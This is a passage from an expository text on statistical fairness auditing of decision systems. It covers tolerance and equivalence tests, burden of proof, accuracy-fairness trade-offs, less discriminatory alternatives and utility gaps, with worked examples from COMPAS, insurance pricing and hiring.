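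This reasoning is persuasive for a lawsuit, where showing significance is only the first step, but not for an automated audit that ends in a pass or a fail, because no later step can excuse a harmless gap. Other courts disagree even about lawsuits. The lawyers Maatman and Riley (2014) noted that the decision set the First Circuit apart from other appeals courts, notably the Tenth Circuit.

The figure of 7.14 standard deviations is also less reliable than it looks, because the formula assumes independent results and the department tested many of the same people year after year. The department raised this objection only in passing, so the court did not decide whether it was valid. When each year was analyzed separately, the gap was significant in at least three of the eight years.

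### Testing against a tolerance instead of zero

The usual repair is to change the question. Instead of asking whether the gap differs from zero, an auditor can ask whether it is larger than the tolerance ε:

z = (observed gap − ε) / standard error.

With 1,000 applicants per group and a five-point tolerance, this gives (9 − 5)/2.2, or about 1.8. A system whose true gap was exactly five points would show a gap of nine points or more only about 4% of the time, so an auditor working at the 5% level can conclude that the system exceeds the tolerance. More data makes the auditor more certain which side of the limit the gap is on, and a half-point gap passes no matter how many people the platform screens.

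Many fairness tools instead compare the raw gap with a threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this practice brittle because it ignores sampling error, especially in small groups defined by several attributes at once, such as older Black women.

Tang and colleagues develop the tolerance test for two kinds of audit. In both, the auditor decides in advance which direction of gap would be harmful. The null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough, is that the gap is between 0 and the tolerance, ε₀. The alternative is that the gap is larger than ε₀.

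To certify a violation, the auditor compares how well two gaps fit the data: the best-fitting gap within the tolerance and the best-fitting gap of any size in the harmful direction. If the second fits much better, the auditor declares a violation. The auditor sets the cutoff for "much better" as if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance, because an acceptable system is most likely to look like a violator there. In large samples, this keeps the chance of a false declaration at 5% for a system exactly at the limit and close to zero for one well inside it.

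For screening, the auditor splits a group's cases into two halves and pairs each case in one half with a case in the other. The differences within pairs measure random variation, and the sums measure how far the group is from the limit. If the sums exceed the limit by enough, the auditor adds them to the evidence. Tang and colleagues offer a basic version and a more sensitive adjusted version, but neither keeps false alarms to 5% when a group is exactly at the limit.

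They tried all three tests on simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 cases per group. The results below are for a tolerance of 0.25 and normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Simulated result | Certification | Basic screening | Adjusted screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a false flag, all true gaps zero | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Audits with a false flag, all true gaps exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 27% | 90% |
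| Violations found, all true gaps twice the tolerance | 29% | 32% | 59% |

Certification missed most violations even when every gap was twice the tolerance, as one would expect with 38 cases per group. When half the groups had gaps twice the tolerance and the rest had gaps exactly equal to it, adjusted screening found 58% of the violations and certification found 19%. But on average about 16% of the flags from adjusted screening were false, compared with 4% for certification.

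A screening test should accept more false alarms in order to catch more violations, but the adjusted version does this inefficiently. The differences within pairs average zero whatever the gap is, so alarms based on them carry no information about fairness. In large samples, the test is equivalent to an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level plus a random alarm in 5% of the remaining cases, which gives a false-alarm rate of 12.6% at the limit. Running the ordinary test at the 12.6% level would catch more violations and raise fewer alarms about groups well inside the tolerance.

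### Which mistake is worse

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) also separates two tasks. It uses "certification" mainly for declaring that a system performs adequately for a group, and "flagging" for declaring that a gap exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false flag, so they limit the probability of issuing even one false certificate across all groups. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are false, for example to 10%. Tang and colleagues instead reserve their strictest test for declaring violations.

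Both choices are statistically valid. A regulator who can impose a fine has reason to follow Tang and colleagues, and a hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic system has reason to follow Cherian and Candès. If a group has little data, the regulator would leave the system alone, but the hospital would refuse to certify it.

Both papers test their methods on COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Cherian and Candès looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled high-risk, was more than five percentage points above the average. To estimate how much the gaps could vary by chance, they repeatedly resampled the data with replacement and recalculated the gaps. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the excess was concentrated among the young.

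Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended the software on the grounds of predictive parity. Among the defendants it labeled high-risk, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants reoffended, so the label was wrong more often for white defendants. Cherian and Candès concluded with 90% confidence that this gap was at least 1.87 points. Tang and colleagues reported a bound of 2.51 points at the same confidence level, and certified a violation with a one-point tolerance but not with a three-point tolerance.

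Tang and colleagues describe their bound as stronger, but the two audits used different selections of defendants. Tang and colleagues also treated their estimate of the white rate as exact, whereas Cherian and Candès re-estimated it in every sample. The effect of this difference can be estimated from counts published by ProPublica, the news organization that released the data. Of 2,174 Black defendants labeled high-risk, 1,369 reoffended (63.0%), compared with 505 of 854 white defendants with the same label (59.1%). Treating the white rate as exact gives a 90% lower bound of 2.5 points, which matches the published figure. Allowing for error in both rates lowers it to about 1.3 points, and the 95% bound to about 0.6. Tang and colleagues certified a violation of the one-point tolerance at both confidence levels, but this calculation supports that only at 90%.

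Both papers found a larger gap in a smaller group, white women under 25, for whom a high-risk label was especially unreliable. Tang and colleagues put the label's reliability for this group at least 15 points below the overall average, but they examined many groups, which tends to produce extreme values.

### Who has to prove what

Every test so far on the running example requires an accuser to show that the gap is too large. Suppose instead that the tolerance is ten points and the employer has to show that the gap is smaller than that. The observed gap of nine points is under the limit, but only by 0.45 standard errors. A system with a true gap of exactly ten points would produce an observed gap of nine points or less about 33% of the time, so the employer has not proved compliance, and an accuser can't prove a violation either.

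The table shows what each side could prove at the 5% level for different numbers of applicants, with selection rates held at 56% and 47%. The range contains every value of the true gap that neither side can rule out.

| Applicants per group | Range for the true gap (points) | Accuser can prove it is above 5 | Employer can prove it is below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 to 20.6 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 5.3 to 12.7 | Yes | No |
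| 20,000 | 8.2 to 9.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 applicants per group, neither side can prove its case if the tolerance is between 5.3 and 12.7 points, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. That range includes most of the tolerances someone might seriously propose for this system. In many audits of ordinary size, who has the burden of proof will matter more than a few points' difference in the tolerance.

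Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the firm should bear the burden of proof in a regulatory audit. They use equivalence testing, which Donald Schuirmann introduced in drug regulation in 1987. A company that wants to sell a copy of a drug must show that the copy works like the original, and a tiny trial that detects no difference does not show that. The company must therefore reject the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance.

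For a fairness audit, this involves two one-sided tests. The firm must show that the gap is below ε and also that it is above −ε, so that neither group is too far behind. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to fall between −ε and ε. Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
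- **Insufficient information:** the interval crosses the limit. This does not count as a pass, and the auditor should collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance.

They also want the auditor to fix the tolerance, the confidence level and the sample before looking at any results. Otherwise, someone could choose the limit that gives the answer they want.

Equivalence testing reverses the incentive that a test against zero creates. A firm with a small true gap benefits from keeping good records and submitting more of them, because more data narrows the interval, and a firm that keeps few records can't pass.

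### How much data a fair system needs

The disadvantage is that even a perfectly fair system may lack the data to prove it. Suppose two groups have the same true selection rate, near one half, and the tolerance is five points. To have an 80% chance of passing, the firm needs about

n = 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,700

people in each group. The 0.5 is the combined variance of the two groups' decisions, 0.25 for each. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20% chance of failure equally between the two tests, since the estimated gap can be too large in either direction.

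Huang and Hooker's planning formula covers one of the two tests at a time. Here it gives about 1,240 people per group, but with that much data a fair system would pass both tests only about 60% of the time, and with 1,000 per group, about 45%. With fewer than about 540 per group it could never pass, because the interval would be wider than the tolerance even if the two observed rates were identical.

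These figures assume a true gap of zero. If the true gap is two points, which is well within the tolerance, the firm needs about 3,400 people per group. If it is four points, the firm needs about 31,000. Equal opportunity requires more applicants than these formulas give, because only applicants who would succeed count toward the true positive rate. If that rate is 0.80 in both groups, the firm needs about 1,100 applicants per group who would succeed, which means about 2,200 applicants from a group with a base rate of 0.50.

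An employer with 100 applicants per group each year would need 17 years of records to reach 1,700 per group. By then it would probably have changed its selection procedure several times, so the records would no longer describe one system. The finding for such a small employer would almost always be "insufficient information". A regulator would have to accept a looser tolerance for it, pool its records with those of other firms that use the same software, or rely on something other than the gap.

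An auditor with access to an algorithm can also run it on extra cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests of whether the gap between groups is within a tolerance, for auditors who collect results gradually and can submit only a limited number of queries. The extra cases still have to resemble the people the algorithm will be used on, or the audit will produce a precise estimate for the wrong population.

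### Chance when the algorithm is fixed

In the court cases, chance could plausibly affect who applied or who turned up on a list. A pricing algorithm always gives the same customer profile the same price, so it seems to leave no room for chance. Huang and Hooker point out that the standard audit doesn't account for this. An auditor fits a simple equation that predicts prices from legitimate risk factors and the protected attribute, then treats whatever the equation fails to explain as random noise. That unexplained part is the difference between the simple equation's predictions and the more complicated algorithm's prices. The only randomness comes from which profiles the auditor sampled.

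They rederived the error formulas on that basis and applied them to published car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. The corrected standard errors were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the usual ones, by a factor of up to 2.6. After they adjusted for risk and for location in Chicago, drivers in mostly nonwhite zip codes paid between $34 and $158 a year more than drivers in comparable white ones, and all 34 companies failed the equivalence test.

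Huang and Hooker also tested whether pricing factors were standing in for race. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 companies. With the corrected formula, the effect was statistically significant at all 34, but it exceeded the minimum size they had set, a 10% change in the weight of the pricing factor, at only 16. At the other 18, as with the Boston police, the effect was real but perhaps too small to matter. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method rather than a verdict on any company, because the quotes were all for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, and the insurance industry disputes the measure of risk.

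They say the 10% minimum was their own judgment. For prices, they took a 5% limit from a draft Colorado regulation and the 0.80 ratio from employment law. Cherian and Candès chose a limit of five points for COMPAS without deriving it, and Tang and colleagues assume that someone has already specified ε₀. Drug regulators also need a limit from outside the statistics, but they can ask doctors how large a difference in absorption would affect patients.

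Whether the Boston data show a violation depends on the tolerance. If the tests were independent, the true gap was probably between 0.7 and 1.3 points. That range would show a violation of a half-point tolerance but compliance with a five-point one. More tests would narrow the range, but they would not help anyone decide whether one extra positive result per hundred officers is acceptable when a positive result can end a career.

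## The cost of closing the gap as the limit

A statistical test can show that a gap is real, but not whether it is worth closing. To decide that, designers of prediction systems usually estimate how much accuracy the system would lose at each size of gap, and accept a gap if reducing it further would lower accuracy too much.

### Why the last point costs the most

The system in the running example makes 410 mistakes on its 2,000 applicants, rejecting 240 who would succeed and selecting 170 who would fail. If the designer has chosen the cutoffs that minimize mistakes, the last person selected in each group has about a 50% chance of success, because selecting someone reduces the expected number of mistakes only if they are more likely to succeed than fail.

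To narrow the nine-point gap in selection rates, the designer can select more people from B, fewer from A, or both. The first few changes add almost no mistakes, since they affect people whose chance of a good result is close to 50%. Later changes cause more mistakes because they affect people whose results are easier to predict.

Assume also that the chance of success changes by 0.2 percentage points from each person in the ranking to the next. The tenth person added from B has a 48% chance, and selecting that person adds 0.04 mistakes on average. The 45th has a 41% chance and adds 0.18. The cheapest way to reach any tolerance is to make half the changes in each group, which gives

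extra mistakes = 0.1 × (9 − ε)²,

with ε in percentage points.

| Tolerance (points) | Added from B | Dropped from A | Extra mistakes per 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 8.1 |

Plotting the extra mistakes against the tolerance gives a trade-off curve. Closing the first point of the gap adds 0.1 mistakes, and closing the last adds 1.7. Reaching parity with the fewest extra mistakes also means dropping 45 people from A. This helps nobody in B, but a count of mistakes gives no reason to avoid it.

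### Training a model under a limit

A real designer doesn't know each applicant's odds and has to learn them from data. The task is then to find the model *h* that solves

minimize error(*h*) subject to gap(*h*) ≤ ε.

This is hard to solve directly because decisions are yes or no. The usual method improves a model in small steps, but a small adjustment may leave every decision unchanged or flip many at once, which gives little information about what to adjust next.

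In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found a way to train a model under a limit on the gap between groups using ordinary learning software. They treated the problem as a game between one player who picks a model and another who sets a penalty for breaking the limit.

1. The second player sets the price, known in mathematics as a Lagrange multiplier.
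2. The algorithm converts the price into a cost for each decision. In the running example, a price of 0.1 on A's excess makes selecting a member of A cost an extra 0.1 mistakes and selecting a member of B cost 0.1 less.
3. An ordinary learning program finds the model with the lowest total cost. With these costs, the best model selects members of A whose chance of success is above 55% and members of B whose chance is above 45%, which narrows the gap from nine points to four.
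4. The second player raises the price if the model breaks the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. The program then trains another model.
5. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing course. For each applicant, the finished system picks one of the trained models at random and uses its decision.

The limit in this method compares each group with the whole population, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets two groups of equal size differ by up to ten percentage points. The method handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It doesn't handle predictive parity, which compares only the people the model selects, because those people change with every new model.

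Because the last step draws at random, two identical applicants can get different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a search that returns a single model, though it becomes impractical with more than a few groups. Allowing a tolerance can sometimes remove the need to randomize. In one example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), the most accurate system under exact equalized odds has to randomize some decisions, but the most accurate one under a tolerance of 0.05 does not.

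Agarwal and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Error rates varied much less than the gaps did, and most methods could remove much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census data set, which had the largest relative increase in error. They released their code as Fairlearn, which has since grown into the toolkit mentioned earlier.

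### Keeping a fraction of the original gap

Someone choosing ε may not know what a value such as 0.05 means in practice. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, replace ε with a relative tolerance α, which lets a system keep at most a fraction α of the most accurate predictor's unfairness. Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025), in *Set to Be Fair*, agree that a preset ε is hard to interpret and calibrate, and consider α more intuitive.

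Chzhen and Schreuder study numerical predictions, such as salaries. They measure unfairness by finding the common distribution closest to all the groups' predictions, then averaging each group's squared distance from it. Suppose two groups of equal size have average predicted salaries of $60,000 and $50,000, with the same spread around the average. The closest common distribution has an average of $55,000, so each group is $5,000 away from it.

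An exactly fair predictor moves everyone by that $5,000. It keeps each person's rank within their own group and gives people with the same rank the same salary. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the best predictor for any α is a mixture of two others:

prediction = √α × (most accurate prediction) + (1 − √α) × (exactly fair prediction).

The extra squared error is (1 − √α)² times what exact parity would add. With α = 0.25, √α is 0.5, so each person's prediction is halfway between the unconstrained prediction and the exact-parity prediction. The distance between the groups halves, to $5,000. The average squared distance falls to a quarter of its original value, as α = 0.25 requires, and the extra squared error is a quarter of what exact parity would add.

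| α | Distance between groups | Change in each prediction | Share of the full cost in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $7,071 | $1,464 | 8.6% |
| 0.25 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 25% |
| 0.04 | $2,000 | $4,000 | 64% |
| 0 | $0 | $5,000 | 100% |

The simulations in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* came close to this prediction, although that method uses an absolute tolerance. With two groups whose predictions differed across most of the range, a tolerance of half the original gap removed almost half of the gap in new data and produced about a quarter of the full increase in error. With three groups, the same tolerance also produced about a quarter of the full increase.

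The result was less favorable on real data, when the same method predicted incomes for 207,019 Californians from a 2018 census survey, with white and nonwhite adults as the two groups. At about half the original gap, the method recovered about 61% of the accuracy lost under exact parity, whereas the formula predicts 75%. Part of the shortfall came from the software, which rebuilds every prediction from the person's estimated rank whenever the limit requires any adjustment. This step seems to reduce accuracy slightly. Measured against the loosest limit at which the step still runs, the recovery is about 69%.

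A relative tolerance is easier to explain than an absolute one but harder to defend as a standard of fairness, because it allows the largest gaps where inequality is greatest. With α = 0.25, an employer whose best predictor has a $20,000 gap may keep $10,000 of it, while one with a $2,000 gap must reduce it to $1,000. Two employers could therefore both comply while paying the same groups very differently.

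### Who has to change

The cost of closing a gap also depends on whose predictions move. Chzhen and Schreuder let the designer choose how much weight each group gets. If group A has 90% of the employees and the weights follow group size, exact parity lowers A's salaries by $1,000 and raises B's by $9,000, leaving total payroll unchanged. Weights that favor the smaller group would lower most salaries towards B's. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* weighted groups by size in its three-group simulation, and the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

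The best adjustment also depends on how distance is measured. If the tolerance limits the largest gap at any rank, the best adjustment leaves gaps of ε or less unchanged and reduces larger ones to ε. In a simulation where most of the difference was among high predictions, this left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties for unfairness. A penalty on squared distance moves everyone's predictions part of the way to parity. A penalty on the share of people with unequal predictions gives exact parity to some people and none to others. This second penalty pairs members of the two groups and equalizes a pair's predictions only if they are close enough that doing so requires little change. The people with the largest gaps may therefore receive no adjustment.

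### Meeting the limit in training but not in use

Some training methods replace the true gap with a formula that is easier to optimize. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that a model can satisfy such a formula perfectly and still be very unfair.

One common formula compares the groups' average scores rather than the shares of people above the cutoff. For example, groups A and B might each have ten people, with a cutoff of zero. In A, nine people score 1 and one scores −9. In B, nine score −1 and one scores 9. Both averages are zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero, but the system selects 90% of A and 10% of B.

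The formula also doesn't account for where the cutoff is. Adding the same number to everyone's score can change who is selected without changing the difference between the averages. Complex models make the problem worse, because they can satisfy the formula by giving extreme scores to a few people. When Lohaus and colleagues trained complex models on 1,000 income records, tightening the limit had no effect on the true gap. It reduced the gap only when they forced the models to be simpler.

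A more elaborate method limits both an upper and a lower bound on the true gap. On the paper's example data, no model could meet both limits when they were equal and no higher than 1.13. Two selection rates can never differ by more than 1, so the only equal limits a model could meet were too loose to rule out any gap.

Lohaus and colleagues use the formula only to generate candidate models. They vary its weight, which moves the result from favoring one group to favoring the other. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight between the extremes makes the gap zero. They search for that weight by measuring the true gap directly. Their guarantee holds to within sampling error.

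A model trained to limit the true gap, measured on its actual decisions, can still fail parity on new cases. In the experiments in *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), such models tended to place many people very close to the cutoff, so slight changes in the data moved some of them across it and broke parity.

Later methods give more precise guarantees about new cases:

- For a simple linear model, Chzhen and Schreuder aim for a stricter target than α to allow for estimation error. If the unfairness in the data isn't clearly larger than the noise, they impose exact parity.
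- The method of Cohen and colleagues, which aims for exact parity when a system may return several possible labels, limits violations for any distribution of data and however poor the underlying probability estimates are.
- Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, require equal predictions across groups for people of the same underlying ability. They give rules for meeting a preset limit with high probability, but their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks slowly. Halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

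All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Even when that is true, a substantial gap can remain. In a comparison of white, Black and Asian Californians, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* set the tolerance to zero and met it almost perfectly on the data used for the adjustment. On new data, the largest gap was still 29% of its original size. It was between Black and Asian adults, so an auditor who compared each group only with white adults would have missed it.

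### Error bands on the curve

A designer who reads a tolerance off a curve relies on estimates of both the gap and the extra mistakes that come from narrowing it. In the running example, the estimated gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. The estimate of extra mistakes is even less certain. Moving to exact parity changes 90 decisions, and each change either adds a mistake or removes one. The expected net change is 8.1 extra mistakes, with a standard error of about 9.4, so a 95% interval runs from about 10 fewer mistakes to 27 more.

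With 2,000 applicants, the designer can't tell whether parity causes any loss. An average result would need about 10,500 applicants to differ significantly from zero. A single line through the estimates would hide this uncertainty and might show a bend that would disappear with another sample.

For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues put 95% bands around the error rates of their models. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* uses bands of only one standard error in each direction for its two-group simulations, or about 68% confidence. Its three-group and census results come from a single split of the data and have no bands.

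Choosing the best-looking point on a noisy curve introduces another error, because that point probably looks good partly by luck. The designer should choose the tolerance on one set of data and estimate its cost on another.

### Limiting the loss of accuracy instead

The alternative is to put the tolerance on accuracy. The designer decides how much accuracy the system can afford to lose, written δ, and takes the model with the smallest gap within that allowance:

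minimize gap(*h*) subject to error(*h*) ≤ lowest error + δ.

In the running example, allowing two extra mistakes reduces the gap to 4.5 points. Allowing 1% more than the original 410 mistakes reduces it to 2.6 points, and nine extra mistakes are enough to close it.

These results come from the same curve as before, but now the firm has to say how much accuracy it needs, and nobody has to say how large a gap is acceptable. The firm may be better placed to answer the question about accuracy. It then has to justify any gap it could have removed while keeping that accuracy.

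US discrimination law has a similar idea, the less discriminatory alternative. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller effect on the group, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The random urine tests in the Boston case are an example of such a practice.

The legal sources differ on how close the alternative's performance must be. The Uniform Guidelines tell employers to choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", which implies a small positive δ. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative that works equally well, which implies a δ of zero. In *Watson*, four justices added that the cost of an alternative is relevant to whether it would work equally well.

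### How much gaps vary among similar models

The less discriminatory alternative matters largely because accurate models often make different decisions. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, perhaps because they used different variables or started training from different random values. Statisticians call a collection of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

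The California income predictions show how widely gaps can vary within such a set. The most accurate model had an average gap between white and nonwhite adults of 0.1865 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 20% of income. Requiring exact parity in the adjustment data removed more than 90% of that gap in new data. It also lowered R², the share of variation in incomes that the model explains, by 1.3%, from 0.582 to 0.574. A firm that accepted any R² above 0.57 could therefore choose a model with a gap of roughly 20% or one with a gap below 2%.

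In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) looked for alternatives to COMPAS. They found models with significantly smaller racial disparities and a training loss within 1% of that of COMPAS.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a search that either returns a better model or certifies that none exists. It looks for the linear model with the smallest gap among those that meet fixed limits on both kinds of error. Because it measures the actual gap, for example in the share of each group's good borrowers who are rejected, it avoids the problem that Lohaus and colleagues found.

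Such a certificate covers only linear models that use the same data and variables. A lender that has one could still reduce the gap with a different type of model or with better information, such as records of rent payments. The lender could reasonably use the certificate to rebut the accusation that it overlooked a simple improvement, but not to show that the gap is unavoidable.

### Limits on the search for alternatives

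Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, identify hindsight as one of several obstacles to the search. Once everyone's outcome is known, it is almost always possible to construct a system that would have done better. In the running example, a plaintiff could point to the 120 members of B whom the system rejected and who would have succeeded. Selecting 90 of them would have closed the gap and prevented 90 mistakes. But nobody could have identified those 90 in advance, so the employer had no such alternative. A fair comparison has to use data that was not used to build either system.

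Base rates also limit which combinations of accuracy and gap are possible. In the running example, 100 more members of A than of B would succeed, so any system that selects equal numbers from both groups must make at least 100 mistakes and can't be more than 95% accurate. The actual system is 79.5% accurate, so this limit doesn't prevent it from reaching parity without losing accuracy, but it would for a system that was more than 95% accurate.

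Finding the model with the smallest gap is also NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Laufer and colleagues argue that neither this limit nor the one from base rates is much of an excuse in practice, because simple searches often find a model with a smaller gap even when they can't find the best one. They conclude that a purely numerical definition won't work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness for both the alternative and a firm's effort to find one.

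That seems right, but it loses much of the approach's appeal, because a firm that must search reasonably still doesn't know when to stop or how much accuracy it has to sacrifice.

### What a smaller gap is worth

A trade-off curve shows how many more mistakes result from narrowing the gap, but choosing a tolerance also requires judging how many mistakes a narrower gap is worth. In the running example, if closing one point of the gap is worth half a mistake, the best tolerance is 6.5 points. If it is worth one mistake, the best tolerance is four points, and if it is worth 1.8 mistakes or more, the best tolerance is zero. The curve is the same in each case, so that judgment has to come from outside it.

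Chzhen and Schreuder give an explicit formula for the trade-off between error and unfairness. If λ is the weight on unfairness relative to squared error, the best relative tolerance is α = 1/(1 + λ)². Equal weights give α = 0.25. That choice is not necessarily neutral, because prediction error and inequality between groups are different harms and may not be equally important, even though both are measured in squared dollars.

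Designers often avoid naming an exchange rate by choosing the point where the curve bends, because further reductions in the gap bring diminishing returns. For salaries, the bend depends on the scale used to measure error. Halving the gap adds a quarter as much squared error as closing it, but changes each prediction by half as many dollars, $2,500 instead of $5,000. Taking the square root of both unfairness and error turns Chzhen and Schreuder's curve into a straight line, so there is no bend to choose. Squared error is the right scale only if a $5,000 mistake is four times as bad as a $2,500 one.

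The objection is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, where mistakes can be counted. Closing the last point of the gap does add 17 times as many mistakes as closing the first, but that can still be a small number. A designer who stopped at half the gap in the running example would leave 4.5 points in place to avoid about six mistakes among 2,000 applicants. The whole curve would look flat on a chart whose axis ran from zero to 500 mistakes.

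Limiting the loss of accuracy to δ doesn't avoid the problem, because δ needs a justification too. One option is to allow any loss too small to detect. With 2,000 applicants, the firm in the running example could then reach parity. With ten times as many, the same proportional loss would be detectable, and the firm could keep part of the gap. The allowance would depend on the amount of data, which is also the defect of using significance tests to judge gaps.

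If a firm can reduce the gap without losing accuracy or anything else of value, it has no good reason to keep the larger gap, however small that gap already is. This is the strongest result of the cost approach, and it doesn't require deciding how much to give up for a smaller gap. It doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable, since a gap can be unjust even when closing it would require large sacrifices.

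Biased records can also make the estimated increase in mistakes wrong. In the running example, 45 of the changed decisions add members of B. According to the records, about 20 of them would succeed and 25 would fail, so selecting them appears to add about four mistakes overall. If managers had wrongly recorded three of the 45 as failures, selecting all 45 would reduce the number of mistakes.

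## Consequences for people as the limit

Mistakes affect people differently, but counting them treats them all alike. An applicant wrongly rejected for a loan misses an opportunity, while one wrongly accepted may end up in debt. Some researchers therefore limit the utility gap, which is the difference between groups in the average benefit or harm from decisions, and then calculate how large a gap in rates that limit allows.

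Suppose the system in the running example decides who gets a loan. A loan is worth $10,000 to a borrower who repays it and costs a borrower who defaults $5,000, and rejected applicants neither gain nor lose. Per 1,000 applicants, group A has 480 borrowers who repay and 80 who default, so its applicants gain $4,400 on average. Group B has 380 and 90, for an average gain of $3,350, so the utility gap is $1,050.

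Equalizing selection rates could widen this gap. If the lender accepts 90 rejected members of B at random, most will default, B's average will fall to $3,200, and the utility gap will grow to $1,200. If the lender instead accepts the next 90 in the good ranking assumed earlier, B's average will rise by about $100.

### From rates to dollars

In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt derive a general formula for the utility gap. Every applicant has one of four outcomes, and each outcome has a value:

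- *S*: selected, and succeeds
- *F*: selected, and fails
- *M*: rejected, but would have succeeded
- *N*: rejected, and would have failed

A group's average utility is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the share of the group with that outcome. The four shares add up to 1, so three numbers determine them all. Subtracting B's average from A's gives

utility gap = (*S* − *F*) × gap in the share selected who succeed
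+ (*N* − *M*) × gap in the share rejected who would have failed
+ (*F* − *M*) × gap in selection rates.

For the loans, this is $15,000 × 0.10 + $0 × (−0.09) − $5,000 × 0.09, or $1,050.

The shares in the formula are shares of the whole group, so they differ from true and false positive rates. Because more members of A would succeed, the share of applicants who are selected and succeed is ten points higher in A than in B, although the true positive rates differ by only four points. Even a lender that accepted exactly the people who would repay would leave a utility gap of $1,000. Equalized odds guarantees a utility gap of zero only if base rates are also equal.

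### How a tiny gap can be "maximally unfair"

Fadina and Schmidt claim that a system can satisfy ε-fairness, meaning that its probability gaps are at most ε, and still be "maximally unfair". They prove that if the groups differ at all in the share of selected people who succeed, or in the share of rejected people who would have failed, the utility gap can be arbitrarily large, depending on the stakes.

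The proof works by holding the gap in rates fixed and raising the stakes. If the share of people who are selected and succeed differs between two groups by one in 10,000, and success is worth $10 billion more than failure, that difference alone adds $1 million to the utility gap. A regulator usually has to work in the other direction, setting a tolerance for stakes that are already roughly known, such as those of a college place or a mortgage.

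Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that stakes have natural limits in practice, and they prove a more useful result for that case. If none of the three differences in value is larger than *K*, and none of the three probability gaps is larger than ε, the utility gap is at most 3ε*K*. To keep the utility gap within a tolerable loss τ, it is therefore enough to require

ε ≤ τ/(3*K*).

In one of their examples, a college graduate gains $170,000 and a student who drops out loses $60,000, so *K* is $230,000. If a regulator will tolerate an average loss of $1,000, ε is 1,000/(3 × 230,000), which is about 0.0014, or a seventh of a percentage point. This is about 35 times stricter than a five-point limit. By the equivalence-test formula given earlier, a perfectly fair college would need records on about two million applicants per group to have a good chance of showing that even one of the three gaps was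 within this limit.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be when the stakes are known. The factor of 3 covers the worst case, in which all three stakes are as large as *K* and all three gaps change utility in the same direction. In the college example, rejected applicants get nothing whether or not they would have graduated, so one stake is zero and the others are $230,000 and $60,000. The limit then becomes 1,000/290,000, or about 0.0034. An auditor who knows the stakes could also calculate the utility gap directly, without ε. The rule is most useful when someone can put a ceiling on the stakes but can't estimate each one.

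### Equal selection rates with unequal results

In Fadina and Schmidt's example, a college admits 80% of each group. Of the students it admits, 90% of the standard group and 70% of the protected group graduate. If a degree is worth $170,000 and dropping out costs nothing, the utility gap is $170,000 × 0.8 × 0.2, or $27,200. Counting a $60,000 loss for each dropout raises the gap to $36,800.

Even if the college admitted everyone in the protected group, a gap of $3,400 would remain without the dropout loss, and $16,600 with it. In one example, the college has 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group. If dropping out costs nothing, it can equalize average utility by admitting about 97% of the protected group and 76% of the others, but it would produce about nine fewer graduates. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college also has to raise the protected group's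 completion rate.

The example is a good argument against looking only at selection rates. But it doesn't show that a small ε can hide a large loss, because the groups differ by 16 points in the share who are admitted and graduate. An auditor who checked that share, or predictive parity, would find the problem.

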